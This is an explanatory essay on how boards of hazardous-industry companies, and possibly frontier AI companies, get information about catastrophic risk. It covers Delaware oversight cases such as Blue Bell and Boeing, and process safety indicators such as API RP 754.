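# How boards of hazardous-industry firms oversee catastrophic risk, and what information they need

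## What a board does and how safety information reaches it

A board of directors appoints and supervises a company's executives and has final responsibility for the company. Some boards are responsible for a major hazard, meaning a source of harm that rarely causes an accident but can cause a catastrophe when it does. Examples include a refinery, a chemical store, a mine's waste dam, and an aircraft with a design flaw. Boards of companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may also be responsible for a major hazard.

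Few directors see such a hazard at first hand. They read about it chiefly in the routine safety summary, a regular report that management (the chief executive and the executives who run the company day to day) writes for the board. The summary is usually a few pages of rates, trends and incidents. There is no settled view in corporate governance on whether directors can oversee a catastrophic risk from such summaries alone. They may also need an independent risk assessment, in which people who do not answer to the managers in charge of the hazard judge the hazard and its safeguards. Safeguards are the equipment, procedures and controls meant to stop a hazard from causing an accident or to limit the damage.

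Researchers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, looked for studies linking how boards work to safety results and found very few. Their report, *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), instead examines ten well-documented disasters and failures. It concludes that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that it is not yet clear that good governance produces good safety.

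### The work of a board

Most directors of a large listed company are non-executives, meaning they have no job in its management. They often sit on other boards and meet only periodically. In some countries they share a single board with the chief executive and a few senior managers. In others, such as Germany, a supervisory board without executives oversees a separate management board. The tasks are much the same either way, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives a standard list of them in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023). Directors guide strategy, review budgets, oversee large investments and takeovers, and decide how much and what kinds of risk the company will accept. They also set executives' pay, choose the chief executive and can replace him or her.

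Committees do much of the detailed work. An audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and other committees handle pay and nominations. Some companies also have a separate risk committee, which is common in banking but less so elsewhere. The full board normally remains responsible for decisions its committees prepare.

Boards also make safety decisions when safety is not on the agenda. When directors approve a proposal to trim maintenance, buy an ageing plant or merge two engineering departments, they change the chance of an accident, even if the proposal discusses only cost. OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) includes a self-assessment question for senior leaders on whether they consider a plant's age, condition and past incidents when they reduce its budget.

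Management prepares the board's papers and chooses what goes into them and how to phrase it. Directors have a legal duty to inform themselves, but the OECD acknowledges in its governance principles that non-executives do not typically have the same access to information as senior managers. It suggests giving them direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. This access helps only if directors know what to ask. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, called on BP to appoint an additional director with expertise in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants.

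### Everyday injuries and major hazards

A board can receive excellent news about injuries while the plant deteriorates, because process safety and the prevention of everyday injuries depend on different measures. Handrails, boots and clean floors prevent everyday injuries, such as a worker breaking a wrist after slipping on an oily stair. Level gauges, alarms and shut-off valves prevent major-hazard events, such as a tank overflowing and releasing a cloud of petrol vapour.

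Boards commonly see the lost-time injury rate, which is the number of injuries that keep someone off work per fixed number of hours worked. Twelve such injuries in ten million hours, for example, is a rate of 1.2 per million hours. These injuries happen often enough to show a trend over several years, but major accidents are too rare for that. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year and a badly run plant has a 1-in-100 chance. The well-run plant has about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a major accident (0.999^10), and the badly run plant has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10). A director who knows only that a plant has had no major accidents in ten years can therefore hardly tell whether it is well run.

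The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily show that all is well and may breed complacency. The panel said, as CBS News reported, that before the Texas City accident BP had mistakenly read improving injury rates "as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". Krause writes in *Needed*, an opinion piece on what boards should ask about safety, that boards in high-hazard industries mostly receive incident rates and often take comfort from low ones. He draws on his own experience rather than a survey, so it is unclear how many boards this describes.

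Safety specialists also distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators, such as the number of leaks of hazardous material in the past quarter, measure harm that has already happened. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), HSE's guide for chemical and other major-hazard companies, defines them more widely, to include the failure of an important safeguard even when nobody was hurt. Leading indicators measure the condition of safeguards, for instance the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Either kind can be used for everyday safety or for major hazards. A count of leaks is a lagging measure of process safety, and the share of staff trained to lift heavy loads is a leading measure of everyday safety.

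### One finding on its way up

Researchers do not appear to have measured step by step how much information is lost between a plant and its boardroom, so the following example is invented. A company has four divisions of five sites each. Every site has 200 safety-critical tests due each quarter, and the company regards 95 per cent on schedule as acceptable.

An engineer at a storage site tests a petrol tank's high-level alarm, which should warn operators before the tank overflows. The alarm does not sound. In a three-page report, she explains that eleven other tanks have alarms of the same make and age, and that six of those alarms are overdue for testing. She cannot tell whether the defect affects one alarm or all twelve, and she advises the site to stop filling the six tanks with overdue tests until someone has checked their alarms. A maintenance supervisor disagrees and blames a loose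 wire.

The site manager has to pick one of the two explanations, and closing six tanks would make him miss his delivery target. He settles on the loose wire, orders a repair and schedules the six tests for next month. His quarterly return to the division then reports that the site completed 194 of its 200 tests on schedule, or 97 per cent, and the box turns green. The 194 include the failed test, because the engineer carried it out on time. The form has nowhere to record that she was unsure about the other alarms or that two competent people disagreed.

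The division adds up the results from its five sites. The other four have each completed 198 tests, so the division reports 986 out of 1,000, or 98.6 per cent. The executive committee sees that figure beside those of three other divisions, each at 99 per cent, and the company total comes to 3,956 out of 4,000. The board paper reduces this to one line: "Safety-critical testing, 99 per cent on schedule, target 95, green." The line is accurate, but directors cannot tell from it that six petrol tanks may have no working alarm.

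Averaging was part of the problem, and it has a known remedy. HSE's guide on indicators describes a traffic-light scheme in which the company's light for a given safeguard turns red if any one site is red on it. If the storage site had completed only 188 tests, or 94 per cent, its own light would have been red. Simple addition would still have shown the division at 98 per cent and green, but under this rule the company's light would have been red too. The rule still could not have shown what the engineer found, because her site never turned red. Its threshold was based on the number of late tests, regardless of which safeguards they covered. The guide also allows a company to give its most critical safeguards extra weight, which would have helped if somebody had decided beforehand that overflow alarms were among them.

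Limited space causes more of the loss, and experts recommend keeping reports short. The same guide advises companies to fit the data on a single sheet and choose few indicators, since busy management teams lose interest in a long list. It accepts that indicators for a whole company will be more generic than those for a plant. The advice is sensible because attention is limited, but it means directors hear about categories of equipment and never about a particular tank. A lower threshold for passing on worries would bring more interruptions and false alarms. The OECD describes "high reliability organisations" that respond strongly to weak signals, often stop work to investigate, and tolerate many more false alarms than is usual in the process industries. Even in such a company, directors could not read every engineer's report, so somebody below them has to select what they see.

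The people who choose what safety information reaches the board are often judged by it. HSE observes that many large companies pass performance targets down the management chain and collect results back up the chain. A manager therefore reports the figures that his superiors will use to assess him. These reports can mislead the board without anyone lying, if the manager gives the more comfortable of two honest explanations and his superior, who has her own targets, does not ask for the other.

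In its study of the ten disasters, HSE found a "demand for positivity", a climate in which boards become unreceptive to bad news and subordinates stop sending it. It also found departments so cut off from one another that critical information did not reach the board, and in many cases it could not determine whether this was deliberate. At the hospital trust in East Kent, where an official inquiry found grave failings in maternity care, board members were angry and hurt at criticism, and the board tried to discredit unwelcome findings, such as those of staff surveys. HSE studied only disasters, and chose these ten partly because public inquiries had left enough documents to study, so the cases cannot show how common such filtering is among companies that have had no accident. HSE suspects that it happens in those companies too.

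### What else a board can draw on

Directors have other sources besides the routine safety summary. The most accessible is internal audit, a company unit that checks management's controls and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. An internal auditor could have pulled the engineer's three pages from the file, but might not have looked. HSE warns that audits may be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, or may confirm that a procedure exists without checking whether it works. In a later study of disasters, HSE also raised the possibility that internal auditors keep to financial risk and overlook safety altogether.

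Outside auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts but do not test its alarms. The company can hire an engineering firm to do that, but the firm will usually hope for another contract. The Brumadinho dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. HSE suggests that contractors may have felt pressure before the collapse to supply the safety documents managers wanted to see.

A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The OECD's guiding principles on chemical accidents define a hazard as an inherent property of a substance or situation that could cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a specified period or in specified circumstances. Petrol is always a hazard, for example, but the risk it poses depends on safeguards such as alarms. Unlike independent assessments, many risk assessments are done by the company's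 own engineers, who answer to the managers running the plant.

A safety case goes further. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the document argues for a conclusion, a sceptical reader can check each step for weaknesses. In the invented case, a claim that the tanks will not overflow would have depended on twelve working alarms, and the engineer's test would have been direct evidence against that claim. Britain's highest-hazard chemical sites must write a comparable document, the safety report, which describes the systems that control their risks.

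Directors also learn about safety from whistleblowers, regulators and site visits. Whistleblowers can bypass the chain of managers if they have somewhere to report and do not fear for their jobs. The OECD wants the board to oversee the whistleblowing policy and a board committee to offer a confidential contact point. Regulators' letters set out what inspectors have found and what the company must put right. They are among the few documents about a plant that management did not write, but a letter addressed to a site manager may not reach the board. On site visits, directors can question the engineers themselves. The OECD asks senior leaders whether they make such visits and whether they have set up direct communication between the shop floor and senior leadership. A director will learn more from an hour alone with the person who tests the alarms than from a day touring a refinery on a route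 the manager chose. Any of these channels may bring a red flag, a warning so clear that directors who ignore it may be in breach of their duty.

### AI companies and four views of what directors need

The board of a frontier AI company may have to approve the same general types of decision. Computing capacity for training a new model is a large investment. A policy on which dangerous abilities would rule out a launch sets how much risk the company accepts. The board may also have to approve the release of a model to users outside the company. The papers for that decision may include findings from an external assessor, an outside organisation that examines the company's models or safeguards. The company's own rules largely determine whether a particular release goes to the board.

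There are four main views of what directors need in order to oversee a major hazard. The least demanding is that they need a working system for reporting safety matters to the board, and must act on the red flags it brings them. Another is that the reports must measure the major hazard itself, especially the condition of the safeguards, because injury rates can improve while the safeguards fail. Some people argue that directors need independent risk assessments, because better figures from management still leave the board dependent on management. Others doubt that any board will reliably stop its own company, and want the decisive check to come from a regulator or another outside body that can refuse permission.

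## The view that a working reporting system is enough

The courts of Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are registered, give the fullest statement of the least demanding view of board oversight. The state's Court of Chancery hears disputes about directors' duties, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears the appeals.

### The case for relying on management

Most directors are part-time and few are engineers, so they cannot check much for themselves. The American judge Learned Hand excused a passive director on these grounds in 1924. "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors," he wrote, and a company that elects someone unsuited to the job cannot then sue him for being unsuited. William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, quoted Hand with approval in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). He added that directors cannot have detailed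 information about every part of a large modern company. Caremark, a health-care business, had about 7,000 employees and ninety branches.

Supporters of this view also argue that board intervention can weaken managers' accountability. A refinery manager who keeps a damaged unit running has to answer for that decision. If directors who know less about the unit start overruling him, he can later say the board had taken over, and it becomes unclear who should have shut the unit down.

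Allen also gave an economic reason for judging directors by how they reached a decision rather than by how it turned out. Investors can spread their money across many companies, so they can let each one take larger risks. If directors had to pay personally whenever a court later thought a decision imprudent, they would choose less risky projects, and investors would be worse off. This argument is persuasive for a failed takeover but much less so for a major hazard, because people who live beside a refinery cannot diversify away the risk of an explosion.

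Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute gives full legal protection to directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence.

Caremark's directors had relied on advice of this kind. The company paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. Prosecutors treated some of the payments as illegal inducements, and the affair cost Caremark about $250 million. But experts had told the directors that the practices were lawful, though contestable, and the outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, had reported no material weakness in the company's controls. Allen found no evidence that relying on such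 reports was unreasonable. He thought a court was very unlikely to find that the directors had breached their duty.

Directors can rely only on reports they receive, so the section 141(e) defence is of little help to them if management never reports on the hazard.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Before *Caremark*, directors could cite *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about employees who broke antitrust law without the board's knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage". Read broadly, the ruling let directors wait for trouble before setting up any reporting.

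Allen rejected that reading. He took *Graham* to mean only that directors may assume employees are honest until they have grounds to think otherwise. He said directors must still try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system designed well enough to give them timely and accurate information. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without information, and that federal sentencing guidelines had by then given companies strong incentives to detect their own violations. He left the system's level of detail to the directors' business judgement, and accepted that no sensible system would catch every violation or guarantee that nobody would mislead the board.

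Caremark's directors paid nothing in the case. Allen was deciding whether to approve a settlement, and the settlement's main change to the board's oversight was a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they never set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. In either case, a shareholder who sues must prove more than carelessness and show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

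The court treated this failure as disloyalty to the company. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do, but they cannot excuse disloyalty. Directors therefore remain liable for damages if they breach this duty, though courts rarely find that they have. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and judges have repeated the phrase since.

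Procedural rules make these suits even harder to win. They are derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether a company should sue, so the shareholder must first give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide that question impartially. Most such cases end at this stage, before anyone has testified.

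### Blue Bell's ice cream

The case that revived the duty concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that makes only ice cream. In 2015 its products infected eight people with listeria bacteria, and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder then sued the directors.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, compared what the complaint said managers knew with what the board minutes recorded. The case never went to trial, so the facts below are allegations, which the court had to read in the shareholder's favour.

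| Period | What managers knew | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported listeria in samples from the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More listeria in Oklahoma, and three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
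| September 2014 | Listeria tests kept coming back positive, ten of them over the year | A recent outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| Mid-February 2015 | The Texas health department had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| Late February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall | The first discussion of the problem, with more information to follow |

Regulators had also been finding faults for years. Inspectors saw condensation dripping into cartons in 2009, and in 2010 they found it again at the same plant, along with a spider's web near the ingredients. They reported these findings to the chief executive, Paul Kruse, but according to the complaint, none of this reached the board.

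The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory tested for contamination, and senior managers reported regularly to the board on operations. The judge concluded that a monitoring system existed and that the shareholder was really complaining about how well it worked. This reflects the most lenient version of the view that a working reporting system is enough, in which almost any regular reporting from management is sufficient.

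The Supreme Court reversed. Strine noted that Blue Bell could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream, which made food safety one of its central compliance issues. Yet the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no requirement that managers send it important safety reports. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* describes the resulting test as covering "mission critical" issues. For those, directors need a reporting system of their own, and general updates on operations do not count as one.

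An outside firm did the sanitation audit listed in the table's September entry, so the board did hear of an independent check on the hazard. But it heard through Greg Bridges, the vice president responsible for operations, who said only that the audit had gone well. Nothing in the minutes suggests that directors asked to see it.

Better reporting would not have solved every problem on this board. Strine described directors with deep ties to the Kruse family, which had run the company for almost a century. After the outbreak, a new investor's representative proposed that Kruse stop serving as both chairman and chief executive. The board agreed, but after Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, it voted to give him back both posts, with only two directors opposed.

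### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing was a harder test because it was far larger than Blue Bell, with more products and a more experienced board. The position of the 737 MAX's engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software to push it back down. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

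Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors go ahead. As in the Blue Bell case, she was judging allegations and the company documents behind them.

Before the crashes, no committee of Boeing's board had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and management decided when to mention it. The information directors received tended to be favourable or to concern production and strategy. Boeing had internal safety reviews and a channel for employees' complaints, but no procedure for passing serious findings from either to the board. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that shareholders also accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production.

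After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe and pointed to possible mistakes by the airline. The directors did not hold a call about the crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. They later decided to postpone any internal investigation until the official ones had finished. Zurn read the documents as showing that the directors treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and legal risk.

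Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and built aircraft, and later that year it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Zurn saw these steps as evidence of what had been missing.

The claim survived on both grounds set out in *Stone v. Ritter*. The shareholders gave enough detail to suggest that the board had no reporting system for aircraft safety and that it then ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. Boeing argued that it had worked closely with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Zurn replied, in effect, that a company's dealings with its regulator do not show that its directors were overseeing safety. She also found unusual evidence of bad faith. After the crashes, the lead director described prompt board meetings and discussions about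 grounding the aircraft. The shareholders alleged that these had not happened, which suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a series of product-safety cases in which the court held that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks. Boeing's directors agreed to settle before any court decided whether they were liable. The settlement was $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and their insurers paid it. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

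### How poor a system can pass

Courts have applied the duty outside food and aviation too. Sidley mentions a drug company, Clovis Oncology, that failed to comply with federal rules, and a car-parts company, Kandi Technologies, that failed to monitor its financial reporting properly. Clovis's board followed its main cancer drug closely, but shareholders said that directors ignored signs that managers were overstating the results of the drug's trials. Kandi had an audit committee, but it met so rarely and briefly that the judge could infer bad faith. Having a committee may therefore not protect directors from liability if it does little work.

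A weak reporting system may still be enough to protect directors from liability. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach its customers, an attack that came to light in 2020. Shareholders sued, pointing out that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years beforehand, although the company's business depended on it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. A board committee was responsible for cybersecurity and had received one briefing, and the judge thought this was poor reporting but not bad faith.

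The SolarWinds ruling shows that the law requires less of a reporting system than directors need. In the invented example of the petrol tanks, the company had regular reports, a target for testing and a clear procedure. Its directors would almost certainly have met the legal standard even though six tanks lacked reliable alarms. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that judges set the standard low because they are deciding whether directors should pay damages, and that a conscientious board will do more than the minimum. But they then need another account of what a good reporting system contains, because the cases largely leave that to directors.

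In these lawsuits, courts also consider the reporting system only after an accident, and they award damages for the company's losses, not for those of the people who were hurt. The lawsuits can therefore affect safety only if directors act to avoid being sued.

In a January 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which for officers covers their own areas and includes reporting red flags upwards. At Blue Bell, managers had laboratory results that the board did not see. An officer who knowingly withholds such results now faces a clearer risk of liability, though a shareholder would still have to prove bad faith.

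### Boeing's safety committee and the door plug

Boeing offers a rare chance to see what happens after a board repairs its reporting system. In January 2024, more than four years after the board set up its Aerospace Safety Committee, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. The crew landed safely, and nobody died.

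The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts. Boeing's rules required a record of such work, but nobody had made one. The investigators blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

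The case counts against the idea that a dedicated committee with regular reports is sufficient. A report to directors about the missing bolts would have depended on a record from the factory floor, and there was none. The committee could have learned of the weakness only indirectly, from evidence about how often workers skipped such records. This does not show that the committee was useless, since the defect was unrelated to the software that caused the earlier crashes, and nobody can count the accidents that better oversight may have prevented.

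An expert panel that the FAA had convened on Congress's orders began work before the blowout and reported a few weeks after it. The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. A reporting system depends on those employees, and adding a committee at the top does little to reassure them.

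### Shareholders' access to board records

Shareholders can plead a case in this much detail only if they can see the board's records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder used it before suing, which is how gaps in the board minutes became part of the case. In the Boeing case, shareholders also obtained directors' emails.

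In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), lawyers advised directors to document their oversight of safety in a form that the company could give to shareholders who ask for its records. This probably does some good, because a board that expects to produce minutes about safety has to discuss it first. It may also encourage lawyers to write the minutes with a future lawsuit in mind.

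In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The amended section lists the records they can normally obtain, which include the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions, but not emails. A shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the further records are necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

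Companies had complained that broad requests were expensive and amounted to litigation before any suit was filed. The change addresses that complaint. A case like Blue Bell's, which rested on what the minutes left out, would probably still be possible, but one like Boeing's would be harder to bring, because private messages between directors and the chief executive helped show how the board had reacted to the first crash. A filtered account of a hazard is also most likely to look complete in formal papers.

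### The duty at an AI company

It is uncertain how Delaware's judges would apply these cases to frontier AI. The question matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Both depend on a single kind of product, much as Blue Bell did, so a shareholder could argue that the safety of their models is mission critical. On that argument, a board with no regular process for hearing about dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards would be exposed to liability.

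The argument is weaker where no law sets the safety standard. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed federal rules, so shareholders could present the boards' failures as failures to oversee compliance. Judges have been much less willing to find a breach when the danger was a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors by shareholders who said the board had missed warnings about subprime mortgages. The judge in the SolarWinds case also gave weight to the fact that the company itself had not broken the law. Directors of an AI company who approved a harmful release would therefore be at greater legal risk if the company had violated a statute than if it had only departed from its own safety policy.

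## The view that boards need measures of the major hazard

Delaware's judges expect directors to have a system for reporting a company's central dangers, but largely let directors decide what the system should report. Accident investigators and safety regulators have been more specific. They argue that boards fail because they watch the wrong numbers, chiefly injury rates, and because few directors could interpret better ones. They say a board needs regular measures of the major hazard itself, and directors who know enough to question those measures.

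Management still supplies the figures. The view changes what goes into the routine safety summary and who reads it, but not who writes it.

### What four safety bodies ask of a board

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, gave the best-known statement of this view in 2007, after interviewing more than 700 people about BP's five US refineries. It recommended that refinery managers, executives and the board all use the same set of leading and lagging indicators of process safety.

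The Baker Panel found that BP had tracked some relevant figures before the Texas City explosion, but apparently did not understand or accept what they showed about the risk of a major accident. The panel also asked for more expertise, though its formal recommendation on expertise covers executives, managers, workers and contractors, not directors. For the board, it suggested seven principles from a 2006 report on workplace safety that HSE had commissioned. Under those principles, every director should understand the main safety issues in the business, and at least one should oversee and challenge the way the company governs safety.

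The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise, and in 2020 it extended that advice to all offshore oil and gas companies. It wants each board to have a "board champion" who raises process safety at every meeting. It also wants boards to receive monthly briefings, quarterly reviews and immediate news of incidents, and companies to report leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, to shareholders in the annual report.

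In its 2012 guidance, the OECD gives senior leaders a list of questions to answer on a three-point scale, and tells them not to pass the list to their safety manager. One question is whether anyone explains the purpose and content of the indicators when presenting them. Another is whether leaders stay in their posts long enough to see how their decisions affect safety.

HSE's advice to boards is the most general. *Leading health and safety at work* (2013), which it published with Britain's Institute of Directors, is for organisations of every kind, from charities to refineries. HSE's guide to indicators recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for each critical safeguard.

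| | Measures | Expertise | Named director | Board agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker Panel | One set of leading and lagging indicators for managers, executives and the board | Every director understands the main issues | At least one oversees and challenges safety governance | Continuing oversight, with no set frequency |
| OECD | A full set of indicators suited to the site's level of risk | Training for all senior leaders | One director responsible for process safety | Every meeting |
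| HSE | A leading and a lagging indicator for each critical safeguard | Competent advice, which can come from outside the board | A "health and safety director", in guidance of 2001 | Regularly |
| CSB | Leading and lagging indicators, for shareholders as well as the board | At least one director with relevant education, experience and training | A champion who leads the board's oversight | Every meeting |

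The main disagreement is over expertise. The CSB wants one director who could judge a technical answer, while the OECD wants every director to know which questions to ask. The bodies also give the named director different jobs. A director responsible for process safety may come to defend the company's programme, whereas one whose job is to challenge it has a reason to keep looking for faults. A board can have both, but small boards may give both jobs to the same person.

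### The four tiers of API RP 754

Directors can compare one plant or company with another only if everyone counts the same things. In 2007 CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, to develop common indicators with the United Steelworkers union. The union left the drafting committee in 2009 because it thought management had too many of the votes. API published the first edition of its *Recommended Practice 754*, a voluntary standard with four tiers, in April 2010.

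Tier 1 consists of serious releases, in which material escapes from the pipes, tanks or other equipment that should contain it. A release belongs in this tier if, for example, it kills a worker, starts a fire that costs the company at least $100,000, or leads officials to evacuate the neighbourhood. It also belongs there if enough material escapes. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), which follows the standard's second edition and comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported engineering body, gives the example of ten barrels of petrol leaking onto concrete within an hour. The petrol weighs about 1,400 kilograms, which is above the 1,000-kilogram threshold, so the leak is a Tier 1 event even if nobody is hurt.

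Tier 2 consists of smaller releases, such as one that causes a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000.

Tier 3 covers events that challenged a safeguard or revealed a faulty one without leading to a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release. For example, a relief valve may have opened because pressure rose too high, or a test may have shown that an emergency shutdown valve was stuck open.

Tier 4 measures the routine work that keeps safeguards reliable, such as inspecting and testing safety-critical equipment on time. In the earlier petrol tank example, the six overdue alarm tests belong in Tier 4 and the alarm that failed belongs in Tier 3.

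API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting, and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside individual plants. This division is awkward for a board because the first two tiers have standard definitions but cover rare events. CSB warned in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, an assessment of the first edition, that such events were probably too few to measure performance at a single site, or even at many companies.

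Suppose a plant averages two Tier 1 or Tier 2 events a year, and the events are independent. By chance alone, about one year in seven will have no events, and about one in seven will have four or more. If a year with four events follows a year with none, directors cannot tell from the count whether the plant has deteriorated. Tiers 3 and 4 provide many more observations, but the CSB objected that they have no standard definitions, so they are useful only for tracking one site over time.

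### One board page for one plant

The following page is invented. It describes a chemical plant with 500 employees, who work a total of a million hours a year. The plant has 200 safety-critical tests due each quarter.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries per million hours, previous 12 months | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Releases in Tiers 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
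| Times a safety system had to act (Tier 3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Failed tests of safety-critical equipment (Tier 3) | 2 of 198 | 4 of 189 | 5 of 182 | 7 of 175 |
| Safety-critical tests overdue at end of quarter (Tier 4) | 8 | 19 | 37 | 62 |
| Longest delay to a test, in months (Tier 4) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A summary limited to injuries and accidents would include only the first two rows. Directors would learn that the injury rate had fallen by 60 per cent in a year and that the plant had gone two quarters without a release, and they would probably conclude that the plant manager was doing a good job.

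The other rows give them reason to worry. The number of overdue tests has risen from 8 to 62. Technicians are doing fewer tests but finding more faults, and the failure rate has risen from 1 per cent in the first quarter to 4 per cent in the fourth. If the untested equipment fails at the same rate, two or three of the 62 overdue items are already broken, and nobody knows which. The plant is also relying on its safety systems more often. At least one test that was eight months overdue in the fourth quarter was already two months overdue in the second, so it has been late on three successive pages.

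Postponing maintenance could explain both the falling injury rate and the growing backlog. Maintenance is risky work, so fewer people may get hurt for a while when a plant does less of it.

The page does not show what the 62 items protect. Directors would have to ask whether the items include the alarms on the largest tanks, who approved each delay, and whether the plant should keep using the equipment in the meantime. A director who has run a plant would probably think of these questions sooner and be less likely to accept a promise to catch up next quarter.

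Trends in reports of near misses (events that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances) can be hard to interpret. CCPS points out that when a company starts collecting these reports, an initial rise is a good sign, because employees have become more alert to process safety. If a board treats every rise as a failure, it will soon receive fewer reports.

### Objections and replies

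Managers can improve an indicator without making the plant safer. API's standard lets companies define their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators, as Keim explained to CSB on the association's behalf. At the invented plant, the manager could remove much of the backlog by requiring a test every twelve months instead of every six, or by deciding that some valves are no longer safety-critical. Fixed definitions also leave gaps. A steady leak of ten barrels of petrol over two weeks falls outside Tiers 1 and 2 because it never reaches the threshold in any one hour. CCPS lets the company decide whether to record such a leak in Tier 3.

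Figures can also be wrong when managers have not manipulated them. The Baker Panel concluded that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses. Several refinery workers told the panel that they wrote down what had happened and gave it to a supervisor, but did not know whether the supervisor entered it in the computer.

Supporters of indicators can reply that a board can check figures against each other. If a plant reports perfect testing while its relief valves keep failing in use, the two figures contradict each other, and HSE recommends paired indicators partly for this reason. Directors can also insist on approving any change to a definition. These precautions help, but the events whose figures are hardest to falsify, such as fires and evacuations, are also the rarest, so a board has to rely partly on figures that managers have some freedom to influence.

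Another objection is that company totals hide the worst site, as they did in the petrol tank example. The Baker Panel found the same problem at BP. By the time formal reports reached the division that ran the refineries, they no longer showed figures for individual refineries.

Besides using HSE's traffic-light rule, a company can name its worst sites, and the OECD asks leaders to monitor indicators for each site as well as for the company. Reporting by site is easy with five refineries but much harder with two hundred depots. It could also punish honesty where sites define their own indicators, because the site with the worst figures may be the one whose staff count most carefully.

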